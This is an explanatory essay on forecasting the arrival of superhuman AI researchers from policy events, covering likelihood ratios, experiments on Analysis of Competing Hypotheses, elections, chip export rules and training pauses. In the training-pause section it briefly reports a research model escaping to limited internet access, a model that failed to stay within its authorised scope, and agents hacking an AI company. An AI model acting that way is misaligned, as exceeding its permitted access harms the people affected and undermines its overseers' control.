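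A model can accurately forecast whether a government will act and still be wrong about how strongly that action supports one scenario over another. In the emergency review example, likelihoods of 60% and 20% imply an overall chance of 30%. Likelihoods of 30% and 30% imply the same overall chance, but their ratio is 1 instead of 3. Even a perfect record on the overall chance couldn't show which pair was right. Nobody can check a model's likelihoods under scenario A until it is clear whether A is true.

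Researchers can test how well models update by using smaller problems with known answers. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues had models infer a user's preferences from a series of flight choices. Most of the models improved little after the first choice. Training them to imitate a program that used Bayes' rule helped, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues found that models whose answers to related questions were more consistent also tended to forecast more accurately. The checks used on a human expert's answers are therefore worth running on a model's answers too.

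A forecaster who uses a model should ask about each scenario in a separate conversation and do the multiplication in a spreadsheet. If the event has already happened, she should use a model whose training ended before it and turn off web search, since news of the outcome in the training data or search results can bias the model's answers, as knowing the outcome biased Fischhoff's readers. She should also reword the question several times to see whether the ratio is stable. Repeated answers from one model are not independent opinions, and even models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

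For now, language models are probably more useful for finding reasons than for supplying likelihood ratios. A forecaster can ask a model to list every plausible cause of an announcement if AI progress is slow, check the list against the public record, and revise her own ratio. An explanation the model finds, such as an old campaign promise or a court deadline, will usually improve her ratio more than the model's own estimate would.

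## Using a table of hypotheses and evidence, and what experiments found

A forecaster who has collected judgements about several events needs a way to compare them. Many intelligence analysts use a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the technique in the 1970s and called it Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). It spread much further than the CIA's Bayesian trials. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) explains that a 2004 American law made structured techniques mandatory, after reviews of the intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq. Official handbooks in the United States and Britain recommend ACH, though neither country tested it much first.

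### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer (1999), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, gives this procedure:

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who see the problem differently. Keep any that merely lack evidence, and drop only those that the evidence contradicts.
2. List the evidence, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but haven't.
3. Put both in a table. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
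4. Reword or merge hypotheses where necessary, and move items that don't help to tell them apart to a separate list.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove that hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and whether those could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, not just the favourite.
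8. Say in advance which future events would change the conclusion.

Heuer wanted to stop analysts from choosing a favourite hypothesis early and then collecting support for it. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, shortly before it did. Heuer argues that with ACH, they would have listed the possibility that India was hiding its preparations, and then asked whether they could expect to see any signs of a test if it was.

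The table below gives illustrative percentage likelihoods for three invented events under scenario A (SAR by the end of 2028 and a takeoff of under a year), scenario B (SAR by then and a slower takeoff) and scenario C (SAR later or never). A plus means the likelihood is 50% or more.

| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister says the country must lead the world in AI | + (90%) | + (90%) | + (90%) |
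| The government publishes a ten-year plan to train more human AI researchers | − (30%) | − (40%) | + (60%) |
| A new law puts government inspectors inside the leading AI companies | + (60%) | + (60%) | − (10%) |
| **Number of minuses** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Likelihoods multiplied** | 16.2% | 21.6% | 5.4% |

The minister's speech does not help distinguish between the scenarios because it was equally likely in all of them. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. In his example, he considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives Saddam Hussein's public statement no weight because Saddam might have said the same thing whatever he was planning.

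However, an item with a plus under every hypothesis can still be useful evidence. If the speech had been 90% likely under A and 50% likely under C, it would get a plus for both, but the likelihood ratio would be 1.8. That is higher than for most policy events, and an analyst who followed step 4 mechanically would discard the speech.

### Counting minuses and multiplying likelihoods

Each scenario has one minus, so counting minuses doesn't rank them. If the three events are independent within each scenario, multiplying the likelihoods gives ratios of 3 to 4 to 1 for A, B and C. Counting gives every minus the same weight, but the training plan is half as likely under A as under C, while the inspection law is six times as likely under A as under C.

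The count also leaves out the priors. Two people who fill in the same pluses and minuses should end up with different probabilities if their priors differ. Someone who started with 10% on A, 15% on B and 75% on C should now have 18%, 36% and 45%, so C is still the most likely. Someone who started with 25%, 25% and 50% should now have 33%, 44% and 22%, which makes C the least likely.

Later versions of ACH use a five-point scale from −2 to 2 but still add up only the negative scores. Mandel and colleagues point out that small differences in how people use the scale can then reverse the result. Suppose five items conflict mildly with one hypothesis and three conflict more seriously with another. The five mild conflicts total −5. An analyst who scores each serious conflict −2 gets −6 for the second hypothesis and prefers the first, while one who saves −2 for extreme cases gets −3 and prefers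 the second. (The paper prints these two outcomes the wrong way round.)

Heuer took the focus on inconsistent evidence from the way scientists reject theories. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a claim about a particular case, such as how soon SAR will arrive, is rarely that easy to disprove. For example, a government could easily publish a foolish training plan a year before AI takes over research, so such a plan wouldn't rule out SAR arriving soon.

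Heuer calls the count "only a rough ranking" and tells analysts that they, not the table, must make the decision. He also says they can replace the marks with likelihoods, but he doesn't tell them to multiply these numbers or to start from a prior. In the method in Britain's defence intelligence handbook, analysts estimate the same likelihoods, convert them to scores from 0 to 4 and add them up. When scores are added, a few events that fit a hypothesis reasonably well can offset one that it makes almost impossible.

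### Trained analysts and the four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had worked in the job for 14 months on average. They randomly assigned half to take their scheduled ACH training before the experiment and use ACH during it. The other half trained afterwards and could use any method they liked.

The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. The analysts also received 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages, and the percentage of each tribe that shared each trait. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

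The analysts using ACH were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21. Random answers would have been off by 33. The gap between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.14), so the experiment provides no evidence that ACH helped and only weak evidence that it reduced accuracy. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without.

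ACH did make people much better at rating how useful each fact was. Its users' ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But the ACH users who rated the facts best were hardly more accurate about the tribe than other ACH users, whereas in the other group better ratings went with better answers. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH makes people compare hypotheses one fact at a time and then gives them a poor rule for combining the facts.

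*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) studied the written work of the same 50 analysts, so its results aren't independent confirmation. Only 12% of the ACH group used the tribes' population shares, compared with 52% of the others. The shares mattered because the 12 facts alone fit the smallest tribe slightly better than any other, and only the shares made that tribe unlikely. The correct tribe was chosen by 36% of the ACH group and 33% of the others.

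In their written work, only five of the 25 ACH users relied on inconsistencies alone, as their training required, and most of the rest also counted supporting evidence. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 14 drew a table with hypotheses across the top without being asked. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a short course in ACH more than the effect of following Heuer's rule or of using a table at all.

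### Uncertain evidence

Real analysts seldom receive exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Their evidence was a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with official reliability ratings. Participants had first said what probability these phrases and ratings meant to them, so the researchers could calculate what each person's own numbers implied.

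ACH brought people no closer to those implied answers. In both groups, the stated probabilities, adjusted to add up to 100%, were on average only 13 percentage points from 50%, while participants' own numbers implied 33. Edwards found the same excessive caution with poker chips. Karvetski and Mandel also included pairs of cases that were identical except for the order of the two hypotheses. Answers within a pair differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a gap on the edge of statistical significance. The experiment could measure consistency but not accuracy, because the suspects were fictional and had no true identity.

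In the result most relevant to policy news, ACH users who had rated an informant's claim as no better than a coin toss still gave it, on average, about 30% as much weight as a completely reliable claim. It should have counted for nothing. A forecaster could easily make this mistake with an anonymous report that officials expect SAR next year. She may decide that she can't judge the source and still mark the report as consistent with A and inconsistent with C. Karvetski and Mandel didn't collect these ratings from the other group, so the mistake may not be specific to ACH.

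### Table layout and confirmation bias

ACH is supposed to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the table's layout helps do this. The researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with two hypotheses. One hypothesis had somewhat more evidence for it but far more against it, so anyone who chose it had probably looked mainly at the supporting evidence.

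61.8% of participants chose the poorly supported hypothesis when the table listed hypotheses across the top, as in ACH, compared with 67.3% when they read the same information as text and 39.2% when each hypothesis had its own row. Rows may make it easier to consider all the evidence about one hypothesis before moving to the next. The difference comes from a single problem with two hypotheses, and nobody seems to have replicated it yet, but forecasters lose nothing by putting hypotheses in rows.

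In a second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets solved similar problems in the ACH layout. About two thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% used only supporting evidence, and 15% used only inconsistent evidence. Dhami and colleagues say that neither study tests ACH as a whole. But the Dutch results cast doubt on the reason for teaching it, since most of the participants didn't show the bias it was designed to correct. Dhami and colleagues also describe a 2020 trial in which Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case. Students trained in ACH were as willing to look for evidence of the suspect's innocence as those without the training.

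### Correcting and averaging the answers

In the tribe experiment, simple arithmetic on the analysts' finished answers improved accuracy more than the technique did. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. This reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, or by 35%. They then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

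Forecasters can apply the correction to scenarios by dividing each probability by the total. If a forecaster separately gives A 30%, B 40% and C 50%, the total is 120%, and dividing each by 1.2 gives 25%, 33% and 42%. In the experiment, this had an error of 13 points, slightly less than the researchers' own method. The correction applies only to the probabilities of the scenarios, not the likelihoods. A row of likelihoods doesn't have to add up to 100%, because an event can be 90% likely under all three scenarios.

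The improvements are less impressive when compared with simple guesses. An analyst who gave every tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points, less than the average analyst even after the researchers' correction. One who ignored all 12 facts and repeated the population shares would have been off by 9.5, almost as good as the average of all 50 analysts. Averaging random answers also reduced the error by about as much as averaging the analysts' answers, because averaging pulls extreme numbers towards the middle. But only the analysts' averages came closer to the correct order of the tribes as more answers were added, so the analysts did have some knowledge to pool.

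### Making the table probabilistic

Some researchers have tried to keep the table but replace the counting. Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer’s Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, redraw the table as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each arrow has probabilities. The analyst must supply priors, and software calculates how likely each hypothesis is.

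A network can also represent links between pieces of evidence. If a briefing from one company led to both a minister's speech and a new law, the analyst can add the briefing as a common cause, so that the speech and the law don't count as separate confirmations. An ordinary ACH table can't show this link and would list them as two unrelated rows. Karvetski and Mandel cite another experiment from 2020 in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence.

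Converting the table doesn't supply numbers that were missing from it. Valtorta and colleagues suggest turning each plus or minus into an arrow with the same starting probability, which the analyst must then correct. They had not yet tried the method on real intelligence work.

Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, start from the problem that an analyst may have very little basis for a probability. Subjective logic splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The uncertain part is then shared out according to a base rate:

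probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

For example, a forecaster who has little idea whether a government would pass the inspection law under B might choose 0.2 for belief, 0.1 for disbelief and 0.7 for uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.3, her likelihood is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 41%. Someone with good evidence might also say 41%, but with a much smaller uncertainty, so readers could tell the two opinions apart.

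Pope and Jøsang also ask the analyst to judge what would follow if each item of evidence were false, and they calculate the item's diagnosticity instead of asking the analyst for it.

For three scenarios and a handful of events, a spreadsheet with priors and likelihoods provides most of the benefit of a network or subjective logic. A network becomes worthwhile when several events share causes. Subjective logic helps mainly when the forecaster wants to record how little she knows, though a range of likelihoods would also do that.

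### The case for ACH, and what carries over to AI

Heuer's main practical argument for ACH is that it leaves a record, so other people can find the exact cell where they disagree, though he never promised correct answers. But the record is useful only if it shows how the analyst actually decided. Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that 36% of the ACH users reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table, while none of the untrained analysts whose work they could check had such a mismatch.

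Defenders of ACH can also object that the laboratory problems were too neat, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses and nearly all the relevant evidence, whereas real analysts have to find both. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should work on a harder one. Their reply is convincing for combining evidence, which only gets harder when the numbers are vague, but less convincing for thinking of hypotheses, which the participants never had to do. Heuer's advice on India was about thinking of hypotheses, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether it works.

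Possibly no one has tested ACH on AI scenarios. Researchers couldn't score such a test for accuracy until they knew which scenario was true, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence about the method. They could still run a consistency test like Karvetski and Mandel's, which doesn't require a known answer. They could ask forecasters to put numbers on what each type of policy event implies, then show them invented announcements and check whether their conclusions match those numbers.

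Until someone does, the mistakes in these experiments are more likely to carry over than the exact figures. People who ignored population shares printed on the page will probably also neglect priors that they have to estimate themselves, and forecasters will probably still give some weight to worthless reports. The 61% improvement is much less likely to carry over. It came partly from totals far above 100%, which a careful forecaster can avoid. Averaging also removes only the errors that people don't share, and AI forecasters who read the same newsletters and follow the same benchmarks may all be wrong in the same direction.

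## When a policy event changes the future as well as revealing it

A pause in AI training can both provide evidence about when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive and change that date. A company may have paused after building something alarming, which suggests that SAR is close. But the pause also delays the company's next system, which makes SAR later. A likelihood ratio measures only what an event reveals, so the forecaster has to estimate the event's effect on the pace of progress separately.

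### Keeping two forecasts

Many published forecasts leave policy out on purpose. When Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would likely arrive during 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. That is a conditional forecast. An overall forecast also allows for the possibility that governments or companies slow down, and it is the one to use when planning for what will actually happen. A forecaster can get from one to the other as follows:

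1. Estimate the chance of SAR by some date if nobody deliberately slows AI down.
2. Use the likelihood ratio to revise that estimate for what the event reveals about AI.
3. Estimate the chance of a slowdown before the date, and how long it would delay SAR.
4. Estimate the chance of SAR by the date if the slowdown happens.
5. Weight the two forecasts by the chances of no slowdown and of a slowdown, and add them.

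The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 50% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 10% chance. Her overall forecast is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20%, or 47%. A government then announces that it wants to limit AI training, for reasons unrelated to recent progress, and she raises the chance of a slowdown to 30%. Her overall forecast falls to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. Her forecast without a slowdown is still 50%, because she has learned nothing new about AI.

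She can derive the 20% from her no-slowdown forecast for earlier dates. If a slowdown delays progress by a year, the chance of SAR by the end of 2028 becomes what the chance by the end of 2027 would have been. Suppose her no-slowdown forecast is 5% by mid-2027, 20% by the end of 2027, 35% by mid-2028 and 50% by the end of 2028. If a slowdown has a 25% chance of causing a six-month delay, a 50% chance of a one-year delay and a 25% chance of an 18-month delay, her forecast for the end of 2028 is the weighted average of 35%, 20% and 5%, which is 20%. The delay can be shorter than the slowdown itself. Two years at half speed delay progress by about one year, and companies that keep buying chips during a pause may make up some of the lost time afterwards.

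Now suppose the news is that a leading company has stopped training, and she thinks this was 1.5 times as likely if SAR is close as if it is not. Her forecast without a slowdown rises from 50% to 60%. Applying the same ratio to her forecast with a slowdown, as a rough approximation, raises it from 20% to 27%. If the chance of a slowdown also rises from 10% to 30%, her overall forecast goes from 47% to 50%. She should therefore expect SAR slightly sooner than before, even though the pause itself delays it. With a ratio of about 1.3, the delay and the evidence that SAR is close would cancel out.

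To judge the ratio, she has to ask how likely the pause was if SAR would have arrived by the end of 2028 without interference. If she instead asks how likely the pause was in futures where SAR actually arrives by then, she has already left out the futures in which the pause delayed SAR past 2028, and step 5 will subtract the delay a second time.

She also has to decide what counts as a deliberate slowdown. A six-month halt to training clearly does, and a duty to publish safety reports probably doesn't. Export rules and local bans on data centres are harder to classify, because they can slow AI down without being intended to. She can classify them either way, as long as she doesn't count their effects in both categories.

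### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of the US Congress. The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* attributes the result mainly to high prices and the war with Iran. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue.

Voters would have been angry about prices whether SAR was two years away or 20. They were also angry about data centres, and companies might build more of those if SAR is close, but anyone can already see how much they are building. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.

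The election could still affect the pace of AI. The new Congress sits until January 2029, and Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. By Wiblin's count, Democrats have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a two-thirds majority exists for rules strong enough to slow the companies down.

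Wiblin expects broad support for measures in Congress on whistleblower protection, incident reporting and tighter limits on chip exports to China, and thinks some could go into bills that are hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Most of these would hardly delay SAR, though a law making companies protect their models against theft before they train more powerful ones might. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) relays a bolder prediction by Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer, that a bill regulating the most advanced models will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it.

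Local opposition could matter sooner. Newsroom America reports that voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or limits on data centres. Texas, where much of the industry's building takes place (Mint, *US midterms 2026*, 2026), elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a pause on new data centres until the state adopts tougher rules. The main reason for doubt is that companies can move data centres to other states or countries, as Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer pointed out. Financial analysts don't seem to expect much disruption either. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reports that they still expect strong spending on AI in 2027.

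A forecaster might therefore raise the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 13%, which moves her overall forecast from 47% to 46%. The change is small for such a large political event because a veto could still stop the bill, and the industry could avoid a delay by moving elsewhere. If Hashim's bill passes with real limits on training, she should make a larger change then.

### Chip export restrictions

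Reports in late November 2026 that America had cut off chips to China and South-East Asia combined one government order with two decisions by Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI.

The order, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, aims to stop Chinese companies from getting round export controls by renting chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips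 Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

Nvidia's first decision was to stop selling China chips that it still had permission to sell there. The US government already barred it from selling its best chips in China, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, but allowed it to sell some older Hopper chips under licence. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping those too. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter and that Kress gave no reason for stopping.

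The second decision followed about a week later. Nvidia's manufacturing partners told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their server orders ship. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carries the Financial Times report, says it is unclear whether the halt is temporary. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) calls it temporary but gives no end date.

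None of this is much evidence about how close SAR is, and a ratio of 1.05 seems generous. America has been expanding its chip controls since October 2022, though unevenly, as Morrison Foerster points out. The rule also came days after Jensen Huang briefly stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a cloud company that had leased Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* describes the sequence. The government's announcement uses a new name, "super intelligence (SI) chips", for ordinary AI chips.

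The effect on the date of SAR is probably also small, because the first company to reach SAR sets that date, and that company is more likely to be American. American companies might also get more chips. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* reports Kress's view that demand is so strong that the rule won't reduce Nvidia's total revenue, which implies that other customers will buy the chips that Asian data centres can't. The investment bank Jefferies disagrees and forecasts a loss of $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. The rule may also harm some American projects, since Indian Defense News lists two planned Malaysian data centres meant to support OpenAI.

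Chinese companies have more to lose. Indian Defense News cites research that puts about 24% of China's AI computing capacity in data centres abroad. If China's total capacity doubles every year, losing all 24% would set it back by just under five months. A larger American lead could make a deliberate slowdown easier to agree on. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, favours extending the lead partly to buy time for managing risks. So a restriction that has no direct effect on SAR could slightly raise the chance of a slowdown later.

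Weak enforcement is the main reason to doubt the five months. Chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to China keep turning up there. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of Blackwell chips in at least two Chinese data centres linked to Megaspeed. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The halt in Hopper sales may matter even less. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already largely refused the H200, the main Hopper chip on offer, though that is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion of sales in a single quarter.

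The government could also reverse the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that BIS had earlier advised that export rules don't cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority to regulate such rentals. BIS also said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agencies disagreed. The government has reversed a chip rule before. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it. A forecaster who made a large update in January 2025 would have had to reverse it four months later.

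### Training pauses

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 interfered with progress more directly than the election or the chip rule did. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, the company stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted less than a month. OpenAI also cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

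A pause costs a company money and delays its work, so it is a better signal than a speech. But this one mainly signalled that OpenAI couldn't reliably contain its models. The escape took some capability, but it also reflected a mistake in how OpenAI had set up the system. OpenAI gave a similar reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Someone who had already read about the escape would learn little more from the pause. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 seems reasonable for her, and it raises her no-slowdown forecast from 50% to 52%.

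She can estimate the effect of the delay from her forecasts for different dates. Her probability of SAR rises by 15 percentage points in the second half of 2028, or 2.5 points a month, so a one-month delay across the whole industry would lower her forecast for the end of the year by about 2.5 points. But only OpenAI stopped, so if it has a 40% chance of being the first company to reach SAR, the pause lowers her forecast by about one point, or less if a rival is close behind. Together, the two effects leave her overall forecast about a point higher than before.

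The main doubt is whether the pause made longer ones more likely. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have said it would make sense to pace development, and a company that has paused once knows how to do it again. Raising the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 13% would cancel most of the remaining gain. But OpenAI restarted within weeks and then released a stronger model, which suggests that competition keeps voluntary pauses short.

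That release contained more information about SAR than the pause did. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The forecaster should treat this as separate evidence about capability.

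### Policy changes as AI becomes more capable

So far the forecaster has assumed the same probability of a slowdown however capable AI becomes. But governments react to what AI does, so their 2026 policies are a poor guide to how they would treat much more capable systems.

Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, criticised stories about AI catastrophe for assuming that society would barely notice the danger. He had in mind Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, no event after which everyone would agree it was time to act. Barnett argued that AI companies would release increasingly powerful systems on a large scale over several years, rather than AI emerging suddenly from a small team's basement, which would give governments no chance to react. The gradual release would give people time to see the risks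 and study them, and he expected rules to become stricter and broader as this happened.

His evidence was that governments had already started to act. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had held an international summit, and Congress was holding hearings, all while AI still had very little effect on the economy. He gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

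Some readers replied that this had happened because people worried about AI risk had worked hard for it, and that the trend might stop without them. Others answered that China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes with much less influence from such people, and that the European Union had drafted its AI Act before those worries were widespread. The critics seem right about particular provisions, and Barnett seems right about the general appetite for rules. Another reply was that governments might regulate AI heavily without reducing the danger, since the summit's declaration was vague and nobody knew how to test for deception reliably. Barnett partly agreed, and was more worried about badly designed rules than about having none.

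That last dispute matters less for timelines, because even a badly designed rule affects them if it causes delay. Whether governments would react in time matters more. Sceptics in the same online debates point out that people keep playing down each new AI capability, and that the strong response to covid faded quickly. Those who expect a stronger response reply that advanced AI depends on chip factories that cost billions and that governments can easily find and control.

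Events in the three years since then support both sides. Some of the evidence in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* didn't last, since President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. Public concern has grown roughly as Barnett expected, but federal law hasn't kept up. Policy may also change more suddenly than he suggested. Wiblin thinks support in Congress grew mainly because OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned about the danger, resigned. He thinks a worse incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act.

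Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash could produce crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. They suggest setting thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and pushing companies to shift resources to safer work once AI crosses a threshold, though they aren't certain the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. If a government adopted such a system, the chance of a slowdown would depend, by design, on how capable AI had become.

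This dependence changes how to calculate the overall forecast. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. Without a slowdown, SAR would arrive by the end of 2028 in the first kind but not in the second. In the first kind, a slowdown has a 60% chance of preventing SAR from arriving by then. These numbers give the same forecasts as before, 50% without a slowdown and 20% with one. If a slowdown has a 25% chance in both kinds of world, the overall forecast is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20%, or 42.5%.

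Now suppose governments react to what they see, so that a slowdown has a 40% chance in the first kind of world and a 10% chance in the second. The average is still 25%, but the chance that SAR arrives in time in the first kind of world is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 76%. The overall forecast is half of that, 38%. It is lower because more of the slowdowns happen in worlds where they can stop SAR from arriving in time. A forecaster who thinks governments will respond to capability should therefore estimate how likely a slowdown is if SAR is close, instead of using an average over all futures.

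The same reasoning applies to takeoff. Officials are probably most likely to intervene once AI has visibly taken over AI research, and intervening takes time. Even the November chip rule, which came without the usual prior consultation, gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. Governments would have many chances to lengthen a takeoff that would otherwise last five years, but a four-month takeoff may be over before they have agreed on anything.

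### When officials act on forecasts

Policymakers can also respond to forecasts of capability, including the forecaster's own. If she publishes a scenario in which AI takes over research in 2027, a senator who reads it might propose an emergency law even if SAR were decades away. The law may therefore look like stronger confirmation of her forecast than it is.

Arguments for new laws already rely on such forecasts. Wiblin urged California to act immediately because of growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, and he mentioned a new report from METR. Lifland and colleagues had sharply revised their own forecasts after what was apparently the same report. If California passes a law for the reasons Wiblin gave, METR's report will have led to both the law and the revised forecasts. Someone who adopts those forecasts and then updates again on the law will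 count the report twice.

A forecaster can include the influence of published scenarios in the likelihoods. Suppose the scenarios have a 20% chance of leading to an emergency law, whether or not SAR is close. Suppose also that officials' own evidence, such as secret tests, has a 20% chance of leading to the law if SAR is close and a 5% chance if it isn't. If the two causes work independently, the chance of the law is 36% if SAR is close and 24% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Without the scenarios' influence, the ratio would have been 4.

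The error compounds when the loop repeats. A forecaster updates on the law and publishes an earlier date, officials cite that date when they propose a second law, and she updates on that too. If three laws in a row result only from her own forecasts, each has a likelihood ratio of 1. If she gives each a ratio of 1.5 instead, her probability of an early SAR rises from 25% to 53% without any new evidence about AI.

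Published forecasts can also change the outcome. A warning that SAR will arrive in 2027 may persuade governments to slow AI down, delaying SAR beyond that date. A scenario in which China catches up could persuade American officials to speed up. In both cases the forecast is one cause of the policy, and its effect on the pace belongs in steps 3 and 4 of the procedure.

It is often hard to find out what influenced an official, but there are clues, such as a bill that repeats a scenario's dates or unusual terms, or a sponsor who mentions the forecast in an interview. If the officials' reasons are all ones the forecaster has already published or read, she can leave her no-slowdown forecast unchanged and estimate only how much the new policy will delay or speed up AI.

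## Combining related announcements: a full worked example

Between 29 September and 4 October 2026, the White House made three announcements about AI. Just over two weeks earlier, the head of Anthropic had called on AI companies to slow down. A forecaster who updates on all four events separately could easily count the same information several times. To avoid this, she has to judge how likely each event was given the ones before it. The probabilities below are illustrations, not forecasts.

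### When ratios can be multiplied

Suppose five policy events each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of SAR arriving by the end of 2028. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.5^5, or 7.6, which would raise a probability of 25% to 72%. This calculation is correct only if the events are independent within each scenario, meaning that someone who already knew which scenario was true would learn nothing about one event from hearing of another.

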